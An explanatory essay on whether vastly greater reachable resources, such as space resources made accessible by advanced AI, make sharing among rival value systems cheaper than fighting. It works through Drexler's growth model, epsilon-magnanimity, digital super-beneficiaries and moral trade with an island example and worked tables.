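# How the amount of reachable resources changes the choice between inclusive and concentrated futures

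## The question and the ideas it needs

People disagree about what a good long-term future would contain. Some want thriving cities, some want wilderness, and some want as many happy beings as matter and energy can support. They can share the world's resources among these aims or fight for control of them. A civilisation that learned to use the resources of space would have far more to share than any society so far. There is a small literature in philosophy and economics on whether having more would change the choice between sharing and fighting. Most of the recent writing comes from people who expect advanced AI to make the resources of space reachable.

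Suppose two groups land on an empty island. The Planters want farms and villages, while the Wardens want untouched forest. Every field the Planters clear takes forest from the Wardens. An even split leaves both groups dissatisfied with half the island, so either might decide that the whole island is worth fighting for.

If the same two groups had a thousand such islands, an even split would give each group five hundred. If the Planters mainly want a secure home for themselves and their descendants, ten islands might be enough, and the other 490 in their share would hardly be worth a battle. But if they think every village is good in itself, the ten-thousandth as good as the first, they lose all the villages they could have built on the Wardens' five hundred islands. They then give up the same fraction of what they wanted as they did on one island. Whichever group builds the first good ship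 might also claim all thousand islands before the other sets out.

### Who controls and who is satisfied

The Planters and the Wardens each hold a *value system*, a set of aims by which a person, group or other agent judges how good a future is. These aims need not be selfish. The political philosopher Rawls (1971) points out in *A Theory of Justice* that a plan of life always reflects someone's interests, but those interests can lie entirely in other people or in a cause.

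*Reachable resources* are the matter, energy and space that a civilisation could obtain and use. They exclude galaxies that are receding too fast for any ship to reach. For the islanders, the amount is one island or a thousand. For a spacefaring civilisation, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars.

An *inclusive future* is one in which many value systems each get enough resources to do well by their own standards. A *concentrated future* is one in which one or a few actors control nearly all resources. The two are not quite opposites, because the first is defined by whose aims succeed and the second by who is in charge.

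Bostrom and colleagues use "concentration" for a growing inequality of income or influence. In their limiting case, one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. This leaves open what the owner does with the resources. A single Planter could own all thousand islands and still leave three hundred as forest, out of kindness or moral doubt, or because seven hundred islands are enough. The Wardens would then have a great deal of forest despite having no power. Conversely, a thousand separate owners could clear every island because they are all Planters. They might also decide by vote. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that under majority rule the majority could ban things that it values little but a minority values highly.

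Bostrom and colleagues mainly want a modest form of inclusion they call *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It guarantees at least a tiny share of very large resources to values that need few resources to satisfy. Their example is a state so rich that 0.1% of its national income would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. It might not matter much whether such a state gives 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gives something. They think this could come about either because many actors with different values each keep some influence, or because one overwhelmingly powerful actor happens to be slightly generous. In the second case, the Wardens would keep their forest only as long as the owner stayed generous.

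### Three shapes of value

How badly the Planters want the second five hundred islands depends on how value, as they see it, grows with the amount of land. Most of the discussion uses three shapes for this relationship. In the table, *r* is the number of islands a group holds, and the last two columns show what the group gains by taking all the islands instead of half.

| Shape of value | Value of *r* islands | Gain when there is one island | Gain when there are a thousand |
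|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *r* | 0.5 | 500 |
| Logarithmic | ln *r* | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Satiable (full at ten islands) | *r* up to 10, then always 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each row has its own units, so comparisons only make sense along a row.

On *linear values*, twice the resources are always twice as good, and each parcel of land adds its own value regardless of what lies elsewhere. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

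With *diminishing returns*, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Logarithmic utility is the standard example: every doubling adds the same amount. The engineer Eric Drexler, in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, illustrates it with money. On a logarithmic scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth exactly as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. (The logarithm also falls without limit as a holding shrinks to nothing, so the formula suits comparisons in which everyone keeps something.)

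The middle row of the table suggests that diminishing returns may not be enough to bring peace. A group with logarithmic utility gains as much from doubling its holding on a thousand islands as on one. If abundance makes such a group more willing to share, the reason must involve some other comparison, perhaps with what it already has or what it could lose in a fight. Drexler acknowledges this and notes that most people would be much more eager to double their present income than to double a life-changing windfall, although the two gains are equal under logarithmic utility.

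*Satiable values* are those that people can satisfy almost fully with a limited amount of resources. Wardens who want one good example of every kind of forest to survive would have satiable values, unlike Wardens who want as much forest as possible. An upper limit matters only if it is low relative to the available resources. In a world of a thousand islands, a group whose wants run out at ten million islands will behave much like a group whose wants never run out. Forethought makes this point against people who think that any upper limit on value makes them easy to satisfy. If they judge the universe as a whole, and the universe is vast, then value rises in almost a straight line over the small range that humanity's contribution covers.

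All three shapes describe what people want for its own sake. Tools and materials nearly always bring diminishing returns, as when a farmer's tenth plough helps less than the first, but we can infer little from this about whether the tenth village matters less than the first.

Linear values also make it harder to say what counts as an inclusive future. Two groups with satiable values can both have nearly everything they want. Two groups with linear values and incompatible aims can have half each, or a third each if another such group joins them. A third may be an enormous amount compared with what the group has now, but it still means losing most of the value the group could have had. People who agree on every number can therefore disagree about whether a third is "enough to do well", because they disagree about which comparison matters.

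### Dividing and gaining

Dividing a fixed stock of land is *zero-sum*, meaning that one group can gain land only if the other loses the same amount. Drexler's model starts with this case, using two actors whose holdings always add up to 1. If the Planters move from half the island to nine tenths, they gain 0.4 of an island and the Wardens lose 0.4. The gain and loss in value may not be equal, however. If both groups value land logarithmically, the Planters gain 0.59 in value and the Wardens lose 1.61, so the change does more harm than good overall. But the Planters still benefit, and the two groups' interests remain directly opposed.

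A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If both groups want more land and every hectare is equally good, moving the boundary between them on the island can't be a Pareto improvement. But if the island grew by half, both could gain, with each group's land increasing from 0.5 to 0.75 of the island's original area.

With a thousand islands, many splits are Pareto improvements over half an island each. A split of 500 to 500 benefits both groups, and so does a split of 999 to 1. But the choice between those two splits is again zero-sum in land, with far more land at stake than before. The term "Pareto improvement" can therefore mislead, because both groups can gain and still have a reason to fight over the division.

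Both sides can gain from a deal even when resources are fixed, if the alternative is a struggle that either could lose. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of animal welfarists who want to reduce suffering in the wild and deep ecologists who want to keep nature as it is. If complete victory is worth 100 to each side and each has an even chance of winning, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. A compromise that removes mainly the animals the ecologists care about least might be worth 60 to each side for certain.

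An exchange like this, in which parties with different moral views each get more of what they think is good, is a *moral trade*. It can involve a *hybrid good*, a use of resources that scores highly on two or more value systems. Forethought's example is a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which would appeal both to people who care only about bliss and to people who care mostly about wisdom. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains that everyone derives value from the existence of such a good, whether or not they contributed to it. If the Planters and the Wardens both love a rare seabird, its survival is a moral public good for both.

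### Hume and Rawls on plenty

The idea that abundance might end disputes over shares is much older than any discussion of galaxies. In *Of Justice*, part of a book published in 1751, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines that nature supplies every person, without effort or uncertainty, with everything "his most voracious appetites can want". Hume thinks that friendship and the other social virtues would flourish there, but that justice, by which he mainly means the rules of property, would never have occurred to anyone. People would have no reason to call a thing their own if they could replace it with another just as good whenever somebody took it.

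Hume finds traces of this in ordinary life. Nobody claims the air as property, and in fertile countries with few inhabitants people treat land the same way. The rules of property also lapse under extreme scarcity, and Hume sees no crime in shipwreck survivors seizing whatever will save them. Property is useful between these extremes, where little is available without labour but labour can produce a great deal. In an earlier passage, reprinted in *Justice and Property*, Hume says that either perfect abundance or unlimited generosity would make justice useless.

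Hume's condition requires that everyone have all that the greediest person could want, so a very large quantity of goods is not sufficient by itself. A thousand islands might be enough for people with satiable values, but no finite number is enough for people with linear values. Planters who count villages would still be short of land with a million islands. In Hume's case, everyone can also reach the goods at once, so nobody can get to them first and shut the others out.

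Rawls adopted Hume's account and gave it its current name, the *circumstances of justice*, meaning the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary. One of these is moderate scarcity, in which resources are not so abundant that cooperation is unnecessary and conditions are not so harsh that it must break down. Another is that people have different plans of life and make conflicting claims on the available resources. Rawls says that the ideals of saints and heroes can be as irreconcilable as any other interests, and he calls conflicts over these ideals the most tragic of all. Only saints who agreed on a single ideal would have no disputes about justice.

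Another condition Rawls lists also bears on the islands, which is that people's powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Hume argues that if humans lived among rational creatures too weak ever to resist them, humans would be bound by humanity to treat those creatures gently, but justice would not apply and the creatures could own nothing. Abundant resources could create such an imbalance if one group gained a long enough lead in taking them. The others would then have to rely on that group's mercy, despite the abundance.

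### Three views of abundance

Drexler argues that abundance lets groups share with little sacrifice, because a reasonable share of an enormous total already brings each group most of what it could hope to gain, and fighting for the rest would put that at risk. Others reply that abundance leaves the conflict unchanged for people with linear values, who consider half of the resources only half as good as all of them, however large the total. Forethought thinks such people are especially unlikely to gain much by trading with one another. A more pessimistic view is that a larger total increases the reward for seizing it first. If there is a strong *first-mover advantage*, meaning that whoever starts expanding first gains a lead in resources or power, the earliest wave of space settlement could, as Forethought notes, permanently control almost everything that will ever be available.

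## The view that abundance makes sharing cheap

Drexler assumes, as a pessimist might, that two parties compete for resources, that whatever one gains the other loses, and that each would take more if it could do so safely. He argues that both should still prefer to share if the total grows enough. Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing instead that many of the things people value would take such a small share of a very large total that a dominant group could provide them almost without noticing.

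### Drexler's model

In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler graphed the rivalry with one party's holdings on the vertical axis and the other's on the horizontal. Every way of dividing one unit lies on a sloping line, and growth moves the line outwards. He compared growth of 50%, which already seems large to people used to a few per cent a year, with growth by a factor of a thousand.

Say the Planters and the Wardens each hold half a unit of land. The table shows what each would have after the growth, with the Planters first.

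| New total | Equal split | Planters take all the growth | Planters take 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.35 and 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 500 and 500 | 999.5 and 0.5 | 900 and 100 |

If the land grows by 50% and the Planters take 90% of the total, they take some land the Wardens already had, and the Wardens drop from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the land grows a thousandfold, the same 90% share leaves the Wardens 100 units, two hundred times what they started with. The Wardens break even at fivefold growth, when a tenth of the total equals their original half unit. In the small expansion, taking 90% of the total is harsher on the Wardens than taking all the growth, but in the large one it is far milder.

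Drexler uses logarithmic utility to measure how much these holdings are worth to their owners. On that scale, half of a thousand units is worth 6.9 more than the original half unit, and 90% of a thousand is worth 7.5 more. An equal split therefore gives the Planters 92% of the improvement that a successful grab would bring. If resources grow by only 50%, an equal split improves their position by 0.41 and a successful grab by 0.99, so splitting equally gives them only 41% of the improvement.

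Drexler then weighs the remaining 8% against the danger of trying to get it. "Greed brings risk", he says, because a party that reaches for nearly everything starts a conflict that a more modest proposal would have avoided. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that the losses could include global destruction. Drexler concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division that the others would find at least reasonably fair.

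A reasonably fair division need not be equal. In the talk, Drexler imagines today's ranking of rich and poor surviving the expansion, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people having only orbital spacecraft, and he says he is serious. He also expects information goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, to make up more of what people want, though he grants that a desire for status or for power over others would weaken the effect.

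### When seizing pays

Drexler doesn't say how risky a grab would have to be before sharing became the better choice, but his model makes it easy to work out. Suppose the total grows from 1 to *R*. The Planters can accept an equal split, or they can try for 90% and end up with only their original 0.5 if they fail. Measured from that starting point, an equal split is worth ln *R*, a successful attempt is worth ln(1.8*R*), and a failed one is worth nothing. The attempt pays if its chance of success is greater than

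ln *R* / ln(1.8*R*).

| New total *R* | Value of an equal split | Value of a successful grab | Chance of success at which a grab breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 14.40 | 96% |

With no growth, any chance of success is good enough, because peace brings the Planters nothing new and failure costs them nothing. With growth of 50%, they should try for 90% even if they are somewhat more likely to fail than to succeed. With thousandfold growth, Planters who expected to win nine times out of ten would still do better to share. This is the clearest form of the argument that abundance favours peace, and it needs no goodwill on either side. (It does need diminishing returns, since Planters with linear values would accept much worse odds.)

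The first row is unrealistic, because the loser of a war usually ends up with less than it had before. If failure leaves the Planters with 0.25 instead of 0.5, the break-even chance rises to 54% with no growth, 65% with growth of 50% and 93% with thousandfold growth. The damage done by fighting is therefore an important deterrent when there is little growth, but it adds hardly anything when there is a lot, because the main thing the Planters then stand to lose is the growth itself.

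In the table, a party whose grab fails gets none of the new resources. If it instead gets a tenth of the new total, the share it was trying to impose on the other party, the break-even chance of success is 73% whether the total is one, a thousand or a million. With logarithmic utility, abundance therefore discourages a grab only if a party that fails loses most of the growth, and not just part of its share.

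That condition is plausible for a war that destroys the industry needed for the expansion or ends with the winner shutting the loser out completely. It is less plausible for a legal or political struggle over resources that will arrive anyway. A company that loses a dispute over mining rights on one asteroid may still become very rich from the next. Drexler's argument is therefore a stronger case against ruinous wars between great powers than against milder attempts to grab resources.

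The calculation also assumes that anyone can choose an equal split, but Planters who expect the Wardens to attack can't choose one by themselves.

### The gap that stays the same

If the Planters are certain to win, taking 90% instead of half adds the same value however large the total is: ln 1.8, or about 0.59. The same is true of doubling a holding, which adds a fixed amount of value at every size.

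The gap does shrink as a proportion of what the Planters gain from growth. After growth of 50%, an equal split improves their position by 0.41, so the extra 0.59 from a grab is larger than that improvement. After thousandfold growth, an equal split improves their position by 6.91, and the extra 0.59 is less than a tenth of that. The difference looks small on Drexler's graph because the axes are so long. But someone choosing between two certain outcomes has no obvious reason to divide the difference between them by an improvement that both include.

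Drexler replies that people judge outcomes from their present circumstances. He takes the contrast between doubling an income and doubling a windfall as evidence that no fixed formula that ignores those circumstances describes real preferences over such a wide range of wealth. On this account, logarithmic utility overstates how much the Planters, who now have half an island, would care about the difference between five hundred islands and nine hundred.

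This seems right as a description of many people, but it makes the argument depend on timing. Drexler says that the parties must face what amounts to a single decision about the whole expansion, and that a series of small decisions would be different. In his model, if the total grows by 50% in each round and the two groups decide afresh each time, looking no further ahead than the end of the round, a 41% chance of success is enough to make a grab worthwhile in every round. About seventeen such rounds multiply the total by a thousand, so the groups could reach a thousand islands without ever facing the 92% threshold.

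The speed of growth therefore matters. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as typical of the world economy, 50% growth takes about twelve years and thousandfold growth takes about two hundred, longer than any government plans for. Drexler expects AI to automate research and production so thoroughly that thousandfold growth happens within the period decision-makers are already thinking about, and he considers this the main break with the past. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on his essay series, still lists the effect of expected abundance on strategic incentives among its main components.

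The same psychology could cause trouble afterwards. If people judge gains against what they already have, Planters who have lived with five hundred islands for a generation may find nine hundred as tempting as people today find doubling their income. Drexler's reply therefore supports settling the division before the resources arrive, and he does want diplomats and planners to have draft agreements ready by the time rapid growth becomes obvious to everyone.

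Another reason Bostrom and colleagues give for settling it early is that nobody yet knows who will win, since advanced AI might first appear in any of several places. They compare the situation to Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. Since most people's returns to wealth diminish fairly quickly, most would benefit from a kind of insurance that redistributes some of the gains.

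Suppose ten groups have one unit each and an equal chance of winning. If the total grows a thousandfold and they share it, each has 1,000 units, a gain of 6.9 in the natural logarithm. If one group takes all the growth, it has 9,991 units, a gain of 9.2, but each group has only a one-in-ten chance of being the winner, so its expected gain is about 0.9. Agreeing to share is therefore valuable insurance for every group while all ten are equally uncertain, but it becomes less valuable to any group that comes to think it is more likely to win than the others.

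Bostrom and colleagues think that returns to power diminish too. They suggest that most people would much rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the expected number of lives is the same. The few people who would take the gamble are a problem for this argument, since they may also be the ones who try hardest to win.

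### A small share of a very large total

In Drexler's account, parties share because each might lose a fight. In the "Cornucopia" section of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues make an argument that could persuade even a party that can't lose. They ask how much the winner would have to give up to be generous.

Their main example is an income guarantee. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year, along with healthcare and entertainment far better than today's. For the 7.6 billion people alive at the time, the income alone comes to about $300 trillion a year. World output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on whether that level is adjusted for differences in local prices. In 2017 the same 5%, shared equally, would have been little more than $500 a person.

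A fiftyfold or seventyfold increase takes only about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two hundred years. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives. According to an online summary of the paper, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, 0.00001% of output might be more than enough to provide the same income. That would require an economy nearly forty million times the size of the 2017 economy, or about twenty-five doublings.

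The example is meant to show that the usual objections to a basic income get weaker as the economy grows. Today such a policy would take a large part of national output and provide much less, and it might lead many people to stop working. In the imagined economy it takes 5% of output, and machines do most of the work. Bostrom and colleagues remark that 5% is about half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give to charity, so the guarantee would not require unusual generosity.

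Their example of a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could end poverty abroad uses the same reasoning. The same fraction of a poor state's output would make little difference. So they think that as wealth grows, people should worry less about how generous the powerful are on average and more about the risk that the powerful aren't generous at all.

Suppose the ruler in one possible future is certain to give 0.1%, while the ruler in another is equally likely to give 10% or nothing. The average gift is fifty times larger in the second future. But if 0.1% is enough to end poverty, poverty is certain to end in the first future and has only an even chance of ending in the second.

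In another example, a social planner cares mostly about what human consumers want and slightly about animal welfare. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. Once the country is rich enough, the planner discourages it by law. A planner who cared more about animals would do so sooner, and only one who didn't care about them at all would never do so.

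Whether growth eventually leads a planner to ban factory farming depends on how the ban's cost changes as consumers get richer. Suppose the ban costs them a fixed sum each year, and that a given sum matters half as much to them when their income doubles. Then a planner who gives animals a tenth as much weight as another planner does will introduce the ban when national income is ten times as high. With enough growth, even a planner who cares very slightly about animals will introduce it. But if richer people want proportionately more of what the ban forbids, it may cost them a fixed fraction of their income instead. In that case, the cost matters equally to them at every level of wealth, and a planner who allowed factory farming at the start will always allow it.

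The failed grab that left the loser a tenth of the total worked the same way. With diminishing returns of this kind, abundance makes a fixed loss trivial but does not change the importance of a loss that grows with the total. The loss of meat is probably fixed, since nobody can eat a thousand times as much of it. Bostrom and colleagues add that good substitutes might remove the conflict between meat-eaters and animals.

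### Reasons for the guarantee, and its limits

Bostrom and colleagues draw the aim of epsilon-magnanimity from these examples. They find a future with such a guarantee intuitively better and give three reasons. The first is that many people alive today would prefer it, especially those whose modest aims go unmet because resources are scarce. Their preference is a good reason to include the guarantee in an agreement they help write, but it gives less reason to an owner who has already won and no longer needs their support.

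Moral uncertainty might persuade such an owner to share. Planters who are nearly sure that forests have no value in themselves may still think there is a one in a hundred chance that the Wardens are right. Bostrom and colleagues mention the idea of a *moral parliament*, an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has influence according to how likely one thinks it is to be true. The delegates for forests would have very few seats, but if the forests they want would take up only a tiny part of the available land, the other delegates have little reason to refuse them. This argument would not give an owner without any doubts a reason to be generous.

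Their remaining argument appeals to ordinary decency. People who want to be charitable, or who feel at least some obligation "to not be a complete jerk", have reason to make a special effort when giving so little can do so much. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also relies on this decency. It replies to well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that anyone who isn't rich by the time advanced AI arrives will be poor forever. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. The post suggests that even if a few oligarchs owned everything, its readers would at worst get a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

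The joke fairly summarises the argument, including its reliance on a single pledge. A follow-up, *Open Thread 415*, acknowledges that a neighbour's "20% bigger moon" might still bother some people.

Bostrom and colleagues limit the guarantee to values that have at least a little support, that limited resources can satisfy, and that face no direct opposition, meaning that they compete with more popular values only because resources are short. A group that wants a library of every extinct language probably qualifies, because the only objection is the library's cost, which growth can pay many times over. A group that wants to stop all predation in the wild does not qualify if the Wardens would object to the project even when it was free, because growth would not remove their objection.

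Another difficulty is that a small share of resources may not satisfy every want. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) criticises a scenario in which differences in wealth from before advanced AI turn into permanent ownership of galaxies, and even the poorest people are rich by today's standards. The post accepts that luxuries bring steeply diminishing returns, because extra rooms in a mansion eventually stop mattering, but it argues that years of life may be different. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running for about a thousand times as long.

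If people want to live as long as their resources allow, no small share will fully satisfy even the seemingly modest aim of staying alive. The owner of one galaxy would live for an extremely long time, but only about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand galaxies. This weakens the claim that a small share is nearly as good as a large one, but not the case for guaranteeing everyone a decent life, which would still take only a small part of the available resources.

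### Three policies for humans and digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply this reasoning to a case where one side's demand for resources has no limit. They think it will become possible to build *super-beneficiaries*, conscious digital minds that get far more well-being from a given amount of resources than humans can. A digital mind might need no house or food, think thousands of times faster than a human, and feel pleasures without getting bored. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year.

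A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would then have a strong reason to give the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom say plainly that the simple version of the theory would let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Most humans would prefer to keep the resources for themselves. The two authors compare three policies:

- (A) humans receive all the resources
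- (B) super-beneficiaries receive all the resources
- (C) super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans receive 0.01%

For a total utilitarian, policy C is about 99.99% as good as B. For ordinary humans, Shulman and Bostrom think it may be more than 90% as good as A, because total resources would be so much larger than today's wealth. If there are 10¹⁸ reachable stars, the low end of the estimate that Bostrom and colleagues cite, humans' 0.01% share would be a hundred trillion stars, or more than twelve thousand for each person now alive.

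These scores allow the same kind of calculation as Drexler's model. If each side regards the other's favourite policy as worthless, humans should accept C unless they have more than a 90% chance of getting A, and the total utilitarians should accept it unless they have more than a 99.99% chance of getting B. Both sides would need extraordinary confidence to prefer a fight. Shulman and Bostrom add that C hedges against moral error and fairly reflects people's different moral views.

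Logarithmic utility alone would not quite produce the figure of 90%. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase is worth the same. Going from one star to 10¹⁸ takes eighteen tenfold increases, and humans who settle for 0.01% give up the last four. They keep fourteen of the eighteen, or 78% of the possible improvement. Counting from today's economy, which uses far less energy than one star gives off, would raise that percentage somewhat. A score above 90% fits better with satiable values, under which twelve thousand stars are about as good to a person as any larger number.

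Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe such a compromise than to prevent either side from trampling on the other later. One difficulty is that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly. The $40,000 income was affordable because the number of people was fixed. If new minds had an equal claim to it and could multiply as fast as someone built the hardware, they would soon exhaust any budget, and an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. A guarantee to each individual therefore stays cheap only while something limits the number of individuals, however large the total resources are.

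Policy C also scores highly because the two sides value resources differently. The total utilitarian's values are linear in resources, so giving up 0.01% of the resources loses exactly 0.01% of the value. The humans get nearly everything they want from that share because their wants are limited. If they too had linear values, and wanted as many human lives as the stars could support, the same share would give them 0.01% of what they wanted.

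## The view that more resources leave the conflict as it was

If humans and digital minds both had linear values, no division of the stars could give each side nearly everything it wanted. A party with linear values that receives half of the resources gets half of what it could have had, whether the total is one island or 10²⁰ stars, because growth multiplies what it has and what it lacks by the same factor.

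### The same test with linear values

The Planters again choose between an equal split and a grab for 90% that leaves them with their original half unit if it fails. With linear values, an equal split improves their position by 0.5*R* − 0.5, a successful grab improves it by 0.9*R* − 0.5, and a failed one adds nothing. The attempt pays if its chance of success is greater than

(*R* − 1) / (1.8*R* − 1).

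| New total *R* | Value of an equal split | Value of a successful grab | Break-even chance, linear values | Break-even chance, logarithmic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 29% | 41% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 53% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 899.5 | 56% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999.5 | 899,999.5 | 56% | 96% |

Growth helps at first because it gives the Planters something to lose. With growth of 50%, they lose their share of the new land if they fail, so they need a 29% chance of success to justify the attempt. But this threshold never rises above five ninths, or about 56%, and tenfold growth already takes it most of the way there. By then the original half unit hardly matters, and the Planters are choosing between a certain half of the total and a chance at nine tenths of it. The threshold for that choice is one half divided by nine tenths, which is five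 ninths whatever the total.

Planters who think they have a 60% chance of winning would therefore attempt a grab at every size in the table. If their values were logarithmic, they would instead prefer an equal split once the total had tripled.

The Wardens could still secure peace by offering more than half. A 60% chance of 90% of a very large total is worth about 54% of it for certain, so an offer of 55% would be enough. But the extra land comes out of the Wardens' share. Brian Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay on compromise gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that cares only about the number of paperclips, with twice the power of a rival that cares only about staples. Both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a fight for everything at the same odds. They prefer a deal only because fighting does damage, and they care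 about the fraction of the total that it destroys, so the loss of one planet out of a billion would not deter either of them.

Values that rise faster than resources would make compromise harder still. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the possible value, so it would rather gamble on getting everything whenever its chance of winning was above one in four. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

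### Views with and without a ceiling

In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask which moral views have an upper limit on value. They call a view *bounded* if no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of value, and *unbounded* otherwise. Logarithmic utility is unbounded because it rises without limit, however slowly. They set such views aside because these seem to share most of the faults of both linear and bounded views, so they give little attention to Drexler's standard formula, which is logarithmic.

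Linear views have the advantage that people can judge each village on its own merits. On other views, the value of one more village can depend on how many already exist, perhaps in galaxies that nobody will ever visit. The main complaint against linear views is that they seem fanatical. Forethought points out that they rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed good society that fills only the solar system. Someone can accept this ranking and still refuse the gamble if they also follow a rule against taking such risks. The break-even chances in the table apply only to parties that act on expected value alone. Planters with linear values and a firm rule against starting wars would share at any odds.

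If a view sets a very high ceiling on value, or applies the ceiling to the value of the whole universe, value still rises linearly with resources in practice. Even if the view sets a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, much depends on how it combines good things with bad ones.

Suppose a view puts a ceiling on value, and one flourishing solar system gets more than halfway to it. If bad things are measured separately, on a scale of the same shape, then one solar system's worth of misery cancels more than half of the best possible score. Forethought concludes that a civilisation spread across 10²² stars would lose at least half of the achievable value if one part in 10²² of it were bad instead of good. People who held this view might want few resources for themselves, but they would also want to police how everyone else used theirs, and extra resources would not settle that dispute.

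A view is much easier to satisfy if its ceiling applies to the good minus the bad. Forethought finds such a view hard to believe, because a tiny change in the balance could then turn an enormous civilisation from worthless to nearly ideal. If Forethought is right, abundance would satisfy few of the moral theories that people might adopt for judging the whole future. The argument is weaker for people who have no such theory and want a home, a family and a forest nearby. It also leaves open how many people will have linear values once they are very rich.

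MacAskill has since proposed another bounded view, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this view, according to a follow-up post, *The saturation view: some responses*, the value of a life depends partly on how many similar lives already exist. Near-duplicates add less and less value, tending towards a limit. Planters who held this view would soon stop wanting copies of the same village, but they might still want a lot of land if there are very many different kinds of good village.

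### Trading as well as dividing

Two parties with linear values can trade as well as divide the land. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor as long as Paul stops eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he thinks the donation is well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a small cost.

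The two can trade because each asks for something the other can give up with little sacrifice. Ord's other main case involves direct opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out, and both people would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

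The deal can work even if both are biased. Suppose each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca believes the two donations together do as much for her side as $500 given to her campaign, and Christopher believes the same about his. Both should still agree to the deal if each values a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to their own campaign. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) formalises such exchanges and argues that they can turn zero-sum games into positive-sum ones.

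The gain in the gun control case does not depend on diminishing returns. It comes from ending a struggle in which each side uses up its resources cancelling out the other's, so parties with linear values can gain too. If the Planters and the Wardens each used half of their land for fortifications, disarming would double the land each could use for other things, even before they made any other trade.

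Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists, who preferred a compromise worth 60 over a fight worth 50, gain in another way, because the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The weaker side can also benefit. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik calculates that the *Nash bargain*, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, is worth about 88 to the ecologists and 34 to the welfarists.

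Tomasik notes that both groups have diminishing returns to control, because they can satisfy their most important concerns first. The example therefore doesn't show what happens between parties with linear values, but we can adapt it by supposing that the ecologists value a thousandth forest as much as the first and still prefer the large animals to the termites within each one. The same compromise on every island would then give each side 60% of what it wanted, instead of the 50% it could expect from fighting. That gain is proportionally the same on one island as on a thousand, so abundance doesn't make compromise more attractive relative to fighting.

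Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts much more reliable and negotiations much cheaper. That would help Victoria check whether Paul is keeping his promise. It is less clear that it would help her learn what he would have done without the promise, and Ord thinks contract law cannot help with that.

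### Why linear parties gain less

Some trades could give both sides nearly everything they want. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines environmentalists keeping the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. The trade works because the environmentalists mainly want to preserve existing natural ecosystems, and the utilitarians don't mind where they create happiness.

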